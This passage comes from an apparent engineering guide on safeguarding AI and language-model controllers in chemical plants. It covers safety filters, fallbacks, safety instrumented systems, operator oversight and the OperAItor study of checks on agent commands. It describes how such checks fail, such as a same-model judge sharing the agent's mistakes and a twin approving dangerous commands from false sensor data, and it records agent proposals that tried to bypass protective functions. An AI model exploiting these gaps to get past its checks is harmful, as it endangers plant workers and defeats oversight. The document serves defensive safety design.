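x_N in a set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe

Here u_AI is the program's command, f is the model and N is the horizon. As in MPC, only the first move, u₀, goes to the plant. The filter computes the later moves to show that a safe sequence of moves still exists after u₀.

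Suppose the level is 0.94 m above the middle of its band, the inflow is 1.00 and the outflow is 0.95. The program's command is to lower the outflow to 0.94. One minute later the level would be 0.96 m, still below the 1 m limit, so a filter that checked only the next minute would allow the command. But the outflow can rise by only 0.01 a minute. From 0.94, it would take six minutes to match the inflow, and the level would peak at 1.01 m. The filter therefore sends 0.945, the smallest correction that keeps the peak at 1.00 m.

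*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) emphasises that the same filter can be placed after any learned controller, so engineers can replace the controller without redesigning the filter. Because the paper's model is statistical, the filter provides safety only at a chosen level of probability.

The filter relies on an accurate model and accurate measurements. If the inflow in the example is actually 1.05, the command of 0.945 leads to a peak of about 1.14 m, even if the outflow then rises as fast as the rate limit allows. As with MPC, there may also be no sequence of moves that meets all the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses this by softening the safety limits and tightening them slightly in the prediction. The revised problem always has a solution, and in theory it steers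 the plant back to states where the original filter works. The paper demonstrates the method with numerical examples, not on a plant.

A filter can't prevent a hazard that its model leaves out. For example, a filter that models only the level will allow a flow that overheats the pump. If engineers use the same model to train the policy and build the filter, both will share that model's errors, so the filter should use a separately built model where possible.

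### Fallback and alarms

Software can switch the program off and return the column to its ordinary level controller. Typical triggers are a missed deadline, conflicting readings from two sensors, a feed outside the tested range, or several filter corrections in a row. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers mechanisms for detecting when to switch and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

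The switch itself can upset the plant. Suppose the fallback is the proportional level controller from the previous section with an integral term I added:

u = 1 + 0.1 · h + I

where h is the level above the middle. If h is 0.8 m, the program has been sending 0.95, and I starts at zero, the flow jumps to 1.08. Setting I to −0.13 at the moment of switching makes the fallback start from 0.95. This protects the next unit from a sudden change but also delays the correction, so close to the limit the jump may be preferable.

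A fallback to the ordinary controller helps when the program freezes or behaves erratically. It doesn't help when a valve sticks or a level reading is false, because the ordinary controller would have the same problem. It may never trigger if the program sends wrong but plausible outputs on time. It may also take over too late. If the level is already 0.95 m and the outflow is 5% below the inflow, the ordinary controller has three minutes before the level reaches its limit.

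Alarms alert the operator, who may understand a situation that none of the software covers. HSE typically assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100. A company that claims a failure rate below one in ten has to treat the alarm and the operator as part of a safety system. HSE cites industry guidance that such alarms should be independent of the process control system and have a simple written response that never varies.

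An alarm is useful only if it leaves the operator enough time to respond. After a complete stop in outflow, the operator may spend most of the three minutes available reading other alarms. An alarm that uses the same level sensor as the program will also fail to sound if that sensor sticks.

### The safety instrumented system

The last barrier is the SIS. Engineers divide it into safety functions, each with one job, such as closing the steam valve when the column pressure passes its limit. Each function includes the sensor, logic and valve needed for its job.

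Most safety functions go years without having to act, so engineers rate them by their probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when the process reaches the limit. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, sorts functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) (IEC, 2003). For functions that have to work continuously, the standard caps dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD.

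| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC advises companies to redesign the process or add other protection before relying on it.

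A valve that has seized open looks healthy until someone tries to close it. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which exercise the whole function at fixed intervals. For a single device with a small rate λ of hidden dangerous failures, tested every T years,

PFD ≈ λ · T / 2

because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. With λ = 0.02 a year and annual tests, the PFD is 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands. The PFDs of the sensor, logic and valve roughly add up, so one poor valve can spoil a function with excellent electronics. HSE notes that the valves and other actuators are frequently the least reliable part.

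The safety instrumented system (SIS) responds to dangerous pressure whatever the cause, including an unforeseen AI fault. It doesn't protect against hazards that engineers didn't design a safety function for, and it can't move a broken valve. It also doesn't prevent poor product quality or wasted steam. When it acts, it often stops production, and the shutdown and restart carry their own risks.

### Why an untouched trip can leave a higher risk

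A project team may argue that its AI can't affect safety because nobody has changed the SIS. But the frequency of hazardous events depends on how often the process needs the trip as well as on how well the trip works:

hazardous events a year = demands a year × PFD

Suppose the column reaches its pressure trip 0.1 times a year and the trip fails once in 100 demands. That gives 0.001 hazardous events a year. The company then installs an AI that runs the column closer to its limits, and demands rise to 0.4 a year. Hazardous events rise to 0.004 a year, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

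| | Before the AI | With the AI | With the AI and quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Hazardous events a year | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Average time between events | 1,000 years | 250 years | 1,000 years |

To keep the original risk, the company now needs a SIL 2 function where the best SIL 1 function was enough before. The last column shows one remedy, testing the trip every three months instead of every year. By the formula above, this cuts its PFD to a quarter. The time between demands has fallen from ten years to two and a half, so the new interval also agrees with HSE's rule of thumb that the test interval should be about a tenth of that time. More testing costs money, and it can't correct a trip limit that was wrong from the start.

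A small change in operation can quadruple the demands on a trip. Suppose the highest pressure each day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 millibars. A trip set 69 millibars above the average daily peak then acts about 0.1 times a year. If the AI runs the column harder and raises that average by 8 millibars, the trip acts about 0.4 times a year. If the AI also controls the pressure more steadily and cuts the standard deviation to 15 millibars, the trip acts less than 0.01 times a year, despite the higher average. The team therefore has to examine the margin and the variation together. A company shouldn't rely on this calculation for an actual trip, though, because real pressure peaks often come from pump failures and other upsets that don't follow a normal distribution.

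A first year without demands is only weak evidence that the demand rate hasn't risen. If demands arrive at random at 0.4 a year, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in twelve months, compared with 90% at the old rate. Counting how often the pressure enters the region just below the trip point gives an earlier warning. IEC 61511 requires companies to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed when they set the integrity level. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the 2016 edition adds a requirement to identify changes that affect the SIS and gives a redesigned control system as an example. Under a procedure for identifying such changes, the company would review the demand rate before it closes the loop.

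The 2016 edition also separates functions with at most one demand a year from those with more. If an AI raised the demand rate on a trip above once a year, multiplying that rate by the PFD would no longer give a sound estimate, because demands would come too often relative to the tests.

### Shared sensors and other common causes

The multiplication also assumes that the cause of the demand doesn't disable the trip. Suppose 0.02 of the original 0.1 demands a year come from a pressure sensor that sticks at a low reading, so that the program sees room for more steam. If the trip has its own sensor, it still works 99 times in 100. If it uses the same sensor, it fails every time:

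0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0208 hazardous events a year

This is about 21 times the original figure. IEC therefore doesn't allow control and a safety function to share a device whose failure would cause a demand on that safety function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

Separate sensors reduce the problem but do not remove it. Both may have the same design fault, or the same deposit may block both connections to the column. If 5% of the failures that cause these demands affect both sensors, those shared failures add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 events a year and double the original risk. HSE recommends different technologies and physical separation to defend against such failures.

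The AI can use the second sensor as long as it can't influence the sensor. With a one-way connection, software can compare the SIS pressure reading with the control reading and switch the AI program off when they disagree. IEC allows the SIS and the control system to exchange operating information if this doesn't compromise the safety functions.

An AI can be a common cause of failure. Separate PID loops usually fail one at a time, but an AI that sets steam, reflux and product flows together can push the column towards several trips at once.

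### How much credit the control system gets

IEC 61511, whose legal force varies by country, limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an ordinary control system not built to the standard. An AI that writes setpoints through the DCS is best counted as part of that system.

When a company estimates how often its control system will start a hazardous event, both editions forbid it to assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one in 100,000 hours. The safety consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast that this is about one failure in 11 years, which most operating companies round to 0.1 a year.

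Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis, considers the figure pessimistic for most loops, since a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten failures a year. He still defends it because it leaves room for human errors, such as a loop someone has left in manual, and because anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller and should have to build one.

The same figure may be optimistic for an AI. It is the lowest failure rate a company may assume without further proof, and a new program could well be worse. A program that acts once a minute makes 6 million decisions in 100,000 hours, and no more than one of them could cause a dangerous failure if the program is to meet the limit. The 60 error-free runs of GPT-4.1-mini described earlier are far too few to demonstrate this.

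The standard also limits the protection a company can credit to the control system. The first edition requires the risk reduction factor to be below 10. According to Primatech, the second edition requires a company that claims more than 10 to design and manage the control system to the full standard. Otherwise the company can count at most one layer of protection in the control system if that system started the event, and at most two if it did not. Each layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layer. A backup controller that runs in parallel doesn't count as an independent layer, because one fault can disable both controllers.

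Suppose an AI error starts a dangerous sequence 0.1 times a year. The project team credits its safety filter, fallback and DCS alarm with a factor of 10 each, and the SIS with 100:

0.1 × (1/10)³ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ events a year

If all three run in the control system, only one of them counts:

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁴ events a year

The permitted estimate is 100 times higher, and it still requires the one remaining layer to be independent of the AI. A filter that shares the AI's server and sensors would earn no credit. HSE is stricter. It treats control system failure as part of what starts the hazard, so it doesn't count the control system as protection. The filter and fallback are still worth having because they prevent many plant stops, but the company can't use them to justify a weaker SIS.

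### Checking an agent's commands on a simulated plant

Engineers can add a check on a language-model agent's proposed actions before they reach the control system. *OperAItor* compares five ways of doing this on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. A reactor feeds a ten-tray distillation column, and the plant makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The model has 113 variables, eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of duty and standby pumps. Eleven simulated safety interlocks act independently of the agents, and six of them stop the plant. The chemistry is partly invented, and the trip limits don't come from a hazard study.

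The test has 20 fault scenarios. Ten have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor, and the others combine two or three. Statistical monitoring detects the fault, software or a language model ranks the likely causes, and a knowledge graph supplies the related equipment and possible actions. A language model then proposes up to three commands. If a check rejects the proposal, the model can try again up to three times.

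The first method checks only that the plant's interface can execute the command. The second adds a judge, another call to the same language model. The third runs the command on a digital twin for 30 simulated minutes and compares the result with that of doing nothing.

The other two methods use ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), a set of fixed rules applied in sequence. The agent has to submit a record with each proposal, and the rules check that

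- the record is complete (T0);
- it cites suitable evidence from a trusted log of plant data (T1);
- it identifies the hazard (T2);
- the action fits the agent's authority, the operating mode and the written procedures, with enough confidence and a recovery plan where needed (T3).

The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. To open the reactor's blowdown valve, for example, it has to cite pressure data and supply a recovery plan.

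The fifth method adds a 30-minute projection, called T4. For a variable with an upper limit, it calculates

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

T4 rejects a command that would cross a protective limit or reduce the smallest margin across all variables by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. The column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar. If doing nothing would take the pressure to 1.21 bar, a margin of 0.4, T4 rejects any command that would take it above 1.28 bar, a margin of 0.2.

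Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with each check. In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted when a fault appeared, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Model | Executable only | Language-model judge | Digital twin | ADMIT rules | ADMIT rules and projection |
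|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The study's summary reports 5 to 8 stops for the three stronger models with checks. Without checks, the same models had 7 stops each when they acted only on new events. Most of the improvement over 18 stops therefore came from the agents' actions, such as starting a standby pump, and the checks added little.

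The checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano acted repeatedly. In one scenario the hydrogen vent was losing capacity, and the unchecked agent kept cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint. This upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum ran low after the fault had ended. When the digital twin checked the agent's actions, the plant kept running. An agent that acts often has more chances to do harm, but the two set-ups also differed in diagnosis and feedback, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason the checks made more difference.

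For Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, the ADMIT rules cut stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. A judge from the same model is likely to share the agent's mistakes. Blocking bad commands may explain little of the improvement under ADMIT. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, but with ADMIT it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, possibly because filling in the record and receiving specific objections led it to a useful action. In a separate test of 20 predefined improper proposals, ADMIT blocked 12, including all four attempts to bypass a protective function.

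Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance. The study also reports total savings of up to $265,000 over the 20 scenarios, but these are not independent of the number of stops, because the calculation includes an assumed charge of $20,000 for each stop, and these charges make up about 90% of the loss without agents.

### Faults that no single action could fix

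In four scenarios, the condenser loses cooling, either alone or with other faults. Cooling effectiveness drops to 0.2. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully provides only about a third of normal cooling at the same temperatures. Vapour accumulates and raises the column pressure, while the reflux drum receives less liquid than the pumps remove. When cooling loss is the only fault and there is no agent, the plant stops about 13 minutes after the fault begins.

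The study simulated the available actions one at a time: starting standby pumps, changing the throughput, opening the blowdown valve, using emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature setpoints. No single action kept any of the four cases within the safe envelope. A combination of actions, or extra equipment such as a second condenser, might have worked. With only these single actions available, the correct response was to escalate to an operator or shut down in a controlled way. Scoring every stop as a failure gives an agent no credit for recognising this.

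### What the matching twin leaves out

The exactly matching twin in *OperAItor* also started each projection from the plant's true state, including any active faults, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The simple diagnosis software ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. On a real plant, the twin would have to start from an estimated state and an uncertain diagnosis. One fault in the study makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. At a true pressure of 4.3 bar, just below the stop limit of 4.35, a twin that used this sensor's reading would start from 3.1 bar and could approve a dangerous command.

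Even this perfect twin didn't reduce stops for the three stronger models when they acted only on new events. Its 30-minute horizon may be part of the reason, because some faults take more than two hours to stop the plant. The ADMIT rules T0 to T3 don't need a model of the process, so they avoid this kind of mismatch, but a false reading in the trusted log can still make them give wrong results. The simulated interlocks always read the true state, so the study didn't test a common fault affecting both the control and safety sensors.

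The simulation paused during each decision, so slow checks carried no penalty. With Mistral 7B and the twin, an average decision took 405 seconds on the study's hardware. A failed reflux pump stops the plant 414 seconds after the failure, which would leave nine seconds to detect the fault, start the standby pump and restore the flow. With GPT-5 nano and the ADMIT rules, a decision took 28 seconds. For that fault, a weaker check that finishes in time may protect the plant better than a more thorough one.

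## Preparing operators to judge, supervise and take over

Several of the safeguards around a control program rely on the operator. She is in charge of an ordinary controller after a fallback, attends to alarms, and handles any fault that the program's permitted actions cannot fix. What she can do depends on her preparation, and each of these jobs requires a different kind.

### Approving, supervising and taking over

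An operator may have to approve each recommendation, supervise a program that acts by itself, or take over when the program fails. An operator can be good at one of these jobs and unprepared for another, even though people call all three "keeping a human in the loop".

Suppose a program in advisory mode recommends cutting the column's steam by 2%. To judge it, the operator needs the reason for the cut, the readings behind it, and time to compare them with what else she knows. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can judge at most 20 recommendations an hour, and only if she does nothing else. If the program sends 30, she has to answer at least ten without checking them properly.

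In closed loop, the program acts without the operator's approval. The program that adjusts the column's bottom level makes 720 moves in a twelve-hour shift, so the operator has to look for patterns rather than check each move. One such pattern is an outflow that has stayed at its limit for half an hour. When the program fails, she has to find out what is broken, what state the column is in and what the program did last, and then run the column by hand.

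| | Approving a recommendation | Supervising a closed loop | Taking over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed change, its reason and the readings behind it | The program's target, its limits and how close it is to them | What has failed, the state of the column and the program's last moves |
| Time | Minutes for each proposal, before the readings go out of date | Regular checks throughout the shift | Whatever remains before the column reaches a limit |
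| Authority | To refuse | To narrow the limits or switch the program off | To run by hand, cut the feed or shut down |
| Practice | Judging sound and unsound proposals | Spotting slow faults in simulated runs | Running the column by hand, starting from a bad state |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A plant does this if it requires an operator to sign off on every recommendation but gives her only 30 seconds to review each one. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a legal requirement alone does not give operators the time they need.

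### Why automation can make the operator's job harder

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators must also monitor a controller that the company installed because it performs better than they do. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens.

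Manual skill fades without use. If the column's program needs help six times a year and five shift teams share the work, each team takes over about once a year. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors may never acquire them. At Romania's Petromidia refinery, advanced control software introduced in 2020 calculates unit settings every minute. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*, operators now enter target product qualities and no longer need to adjust temperatures, pressures and flows by hand. Operators who joined after 2020 may have had little practice making those adjustments.

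An operator can also lose track of what is happening now. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for perceiving the state of the process, understanding it and projecting what will come next. An operator who has controlled the column manually for an hour knows that the feed is getting heavier because she has been correcting for it. If she has only been watching a program control it, she has to work this out from the trends. Bainbridge noted that process operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for the plant, but an operator doesn't have that time when a program fails suddenly.

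Good control can hide a fault until little can be done about it. As deposits build up in the reboiler, the program keeps the tray temperature on target by opening the steam valve from 60% to 70% and eventually to 100%. The temperature starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, so the operator takes over a column that can't be given more steam. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

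Operators can also over-rely on a program, accepting a wrong action because the program proposed it, or under-rely on it, ignoring or rejecting a right one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a case of over-reliance from criminal justice. Users of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agreed with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). The study suggests that the procedure encourages agreement, because staff confirm or modify the software's assessment without first recording their own.

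A high rate of agreement does not prove over-reliance, however. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations for the column are right. An operator who accepts all 100 catches none of the ten wrong ones. If she accepts 90, she may have rejected the ten wrong ones or ten right ones. The company therefore has to measure how often operators reject wrong recommendations and how often they accept right ones. This usually requires a simulator, because on the plant nobody knows for certain which rejected recommendations were right.

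### Experiments in a simulated control room

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of AI support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The researchers divided 92 volunteers equally into four groups. Two groups had paper procedures, one with a plain alarm list and the other with alarms coloured by priority. The other two had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of them also had an AI system.

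Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. They trained for about an hour and then dealt with three faults, each in a session of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, temperature control failed, which threatened to overheat the reactor while many alarms sounded.

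The AI combined two parts: a probabilistic model that identified the likely fault and the relevant step of the procedure, and a reinforcement-learning policy that suggested an exact setting. For the first fault, the model might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ an hour and the policy 5.6. If the policy's value fell outside the model's range, participants saw only the range. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI group with a group that had the same screens but no AI. Each group had about two dozen people.

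Participants with the AI acted sooner. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Scenario | First manual action, without AI | First manual action, with AI | Corrective adjustment, without AI | Corrective adjustment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Reactor may overheat | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

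Participants took their first action significantly sooner in both nitrogen scenarios, but they made the corrective adjustment significantly sooner only when the nitrogen supply failed. None of the differences in the reactor scenario was statistically significant, although participants needed the most help there. Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear-plant experiment with 32 graduate students, in which decision support cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

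Acting sooner did not clearly lead to better results. Abbas and colleagues found that the two groups recovered the plant nearly equally well and that the consequences of the faults were similar. They gave the group without the AI a higher score for overall performance. When recovery times are compared by scenario, however, the AI group recovered faster from the pressure-controller fault, and the groups did not differ in the reactor scenario.

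The researchers measured situation awareness by asking questions during each scenario and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness increased, but they report the decrease in their results section. Participants also rated their awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so if the lower scores reflect a real loss, the participants did not notice it.

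Amazu and colleagues asked participants without the AI which alarm they should verify first and why, but asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about. This could explain part of the difference in scores, but not all of it, because the AI group also scored significantly lower on an identically worded question that asked both groups what would change after their action and why.

Participants' ratings of total workload on a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, although the AI group reported less frustration. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants and found no significant effect of the AI on pulse, skin temperature or skin conductance. During critical alarms, however, average pupil diameter was 5 to 9% smaller in the AI group,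 which they interpret as a sign of lower mental load.

Smaller pupils could also mean that participants were less engaged, which would fit their lower awareness scores. The evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the analysis appears to treat 91 observations from at most 41 people as independent, although repeated measurements of one person resemble each other.

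Colouring the alarms, a simpler change, had a clearer effect on how participants rated their support. In the pressure-controller scenario, the group with the plain alarm list rated its help with priorities at 2.8 on average, while the groups with coloured alarms rated theirs at 4.3 to 4.4. Ratings of the procedures did not differ significantly between the groups with and without AI.

In the experiments described in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), several participants relied too little on the AI. Some did not immediately notice its suggestions, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a full procedure. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures at once, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some who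 did follow the AI skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

The experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's concern about awareness, but it can't test her argument about manual skill, which fades over months, because each session lasted minutes. It also can't show how often people accept bad advice, since the researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal. Experienced operators might do better than students with an hour of training, or they might rely more on their own habits. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a power-grid study that sought people with substantial control-room expertise and tested them in a replica control room. A process company could test its own operators in the same way and include some wrong recommendations.

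### Twelve minutes of warning at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies is piloting Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The software monitors the delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. According to preliminary results in the trade publication BIC Magazine, the software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before alarms. The magazine says this helped minimise downtime and reduce flaring, the burning of waste gas.

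The published results do not include the number of false warnings or of events that occurred without a warning. They also leave out the length of the trial, the range of warning times and what the operators did in response. Without a comparison, it is unclear how many of the five potential events would have happened if nobody had acted.

Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on the response. Suppose similar software on the distillation column warns that the bottom pump is losing capacity and that the level alarm will sound in 12 minutes. A takeover budget with invented times might look like this:

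| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice and read the warning | 1 |
| Find out what the column and the program have been doing | 2 |
| Check the warning against another instrument | 2 |
| Decide, and radio the field operator | 1 |
| Field operator walks to the standby pump and opens its valves | 4 |
| Start the pump and wait for the level to stop rising | 3 |
| Total | 13 |

The response takes 13 minutes, which is one minute too long. The operator can cut it to nine by radioing the field operator as soon as she has read the warning, then doing her own checks while he walks. If actual times vary around these totals with a standard deviation of two minutes, the 13-minute response is too late about 69% of the time and the nine-minute response about 7%.

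An average warning time can also hide warnings that come too late. Warnings of 25, 20, 8, 5 and 2 minutes average 12 minutes, but even the nine-minute response would be fast enough for only two of the five.

Sending the field operator out immediately makes false warnings more expensive. Suppose that over 90 days the software gives 5 true warnings and 90 false ones. The share of true warnings is

5 / (5 + 90) = 5.3%

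and the field operator makes 90 unnecessary trips. The supplier could still truthfully report that the software had forecast five events. It could also quote an impressive error rate. If the software makes a forecast every ten minutes, it makes 12,960 in 90 days, and the 90 false warnings are only 0.7% of them. Most warnings are false because real events are so rare.

The work of checking false warnings may be acceptable, since there is about one a day. If each takes six minutes, the operator spends nine hours on them over the whole period. The larger problem is that she may stop trusting the warnings. If true and false warnings arrive in random order, there is a 30% chance that the first 20 are all false. After almost three weeks of false warnings, she may reasonably stop sending anyone to the pump.

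Engineers can set the software to warn only when it is more certain. If this removes 75 false warnings and one true one, four of the remaining 19 warnings (21%) are true. The change saves the operator seven and a half hours. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much damage the missed event would do.

The new warnings also add to the existing alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, recommends no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. Emerson claims that its software helped the Petromidia refinery cut alarms from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000, and that this brought the refinery within EEMUA's guidance. One alarm every ten minutes is 4,320 in a 30-day month, so 50,000 alarms would meet the recommendation only if at least 12 operator positions shared them equally.

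A monthly average alarm rate shows little about an upset, when many alarms arrive together. In the reactor scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the others. A company with an overloaded alarm system should fix it before adding AI warnings, or operators may not see the warnings in time.

### What Honeywell and Borouge have demonstrated

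Honeywell's newer product, Experion Cognition, is meant to act as well as warn, making both recommendations and automated decisions to deal with abnormal situations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell announced it in June 2026 with Borouge International, a petrochemical producer. The companies demonstrated it in a live proof of concept at Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi.

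Honeywell's head of process automation said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge's plans are more cautious. It sees potential for higher efficiency and reliability, but will do more work to demonstrate autonomous operation and will assess whether to extend the technology across Ruwais and its other plants. The companies have therefore announced a demonstration on a working site, and routine use across the complex is still to come.

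A proof of concept cannot show how the software performs through months of feed changes, failed sensors and overlapping faults. To judge how autonomous it is, a buyer would need to know which setpoints it changed, whether operators confirmed its actions, and how often they had to intervene. A longer record, such as the operators' six-month review at ENEOS Materials, is more useful for this.

Honeywell also expects the software to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may be true while the software works, but if it fails, a less experienced person has to take over more equipment. The companies would need to test such failures before relying on the product to replace experience.

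### A level reading that fell while the tower filled

More experience does not help operators much if the instruments are wrong and nothing on the screen shows it. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a tower that separated lighter from heavier hydrocarbons when they overfilled it. Liquid escaped from the top and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people.

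The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported in 2007 that the tower's level indicator had shown the liquid falling while the tower was filling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The control screens made the mistake hard to discover because they did not show the flows into and out of the unit together. Amazu and colleagues note that the CSB also found outdated procedures and frequent false alarms and readings.

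The distillation column can show how a rising level produces a falling reading. A common type of level instrument measures the pressure difference between two connections on the vessel, a height H apart. For liquid at a height h above the lower connection, it displays

reading = (ρ · h) / (ρ₀ · H)  while h is below H

reading = ρ / ρ₀  once h is above H

where ρ is the actual density of the liquid and ρ₀ the density that the engineers assumed when they calibrated the instrument. Once liquid covers the upper connection, the reading no longer depends on the level. If ρ₀ is 700 kg/m³ and the liquid's density drops from 700 to 600 as it heats up, the reading falls from 100% to 86%, however much more liquid enters. The Texas City instrument was of a different type, but its reading also depended on the density.

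An operator who sees a false level reading fall from 100% to 86% may conclude that the danger is passing. Given the same reading, the level program would reduce the outflow to its lower limit of 0.90 m³ a minute. With 1.00 m³ a minute flowing in, the real level would rise by a metre every 30 minutes. If the simulated level sensor was always right during training, a learned policy would not have been trained to handle a false reading. A language-model agent might even cite the false reading as evidence for its action.

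The flows can reveal the error. They imply a rise of 4 m after two hours, while the instrument shows a fall. Software can make this comparison continuously and display it on the screen. A 1% error in the feed meter adds a 0.4 m error to the estimated level over the same two hours, so the estimate can still detect a disagreement of several metres, but engineers need a second level instrument to correct it from time to time.

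If the program just switches itself off when the readings disagree, the operator takes over with the same false level on her screen. The shutdown message should therefore describe the conflict, for example "level reading falling, flows indicate a 4 m rise", and the procedure should require her to stop the feed until someone has checked the level.

### Designing the screens and the work

A recommendation should appear with its reason. "Reduce steam by 2%" is easier to judge if the screen adds that the bottom product is purer than required and shows the analyser reading and its age. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who rated the AI's explanations higher also had better situation awareness. This is a correlation, and those who understood the plant best may have found the explanations easier to follow. With a language model, the displayed reason may differ from the real cause of the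 recommendation, so the readings should come directly from the plant data.

The AI's advice should also fit the written procedure. Participants lost trust in the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the procedure beside it, so designers could put the suggested value inside the relevant step. For a sample of decisions, the operator could enter her own choice before seeing the AI's. This takes extra time, but it keeps her in practice and lets the company measure how often she agrees with the AI when its answer hasn't influenced hers.

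A supervising operator needs to see how much further the program can adjust the process before it reaches a limit. With the fouled reboiler, the temperature stays on target, so the display should show the steam valve opening from 60% towards 100% over several weeks. The screen should also show the current operating mode, the program's permitted range, and a warning before the program reaches the edge of that range. The control that switches the program off must be easy to find and hard to confuse with anything else. In the formaldehyde simulator, the buttons for closing a window and for emergency shutdown were both blue, and one participant shut down the plant by mistake.

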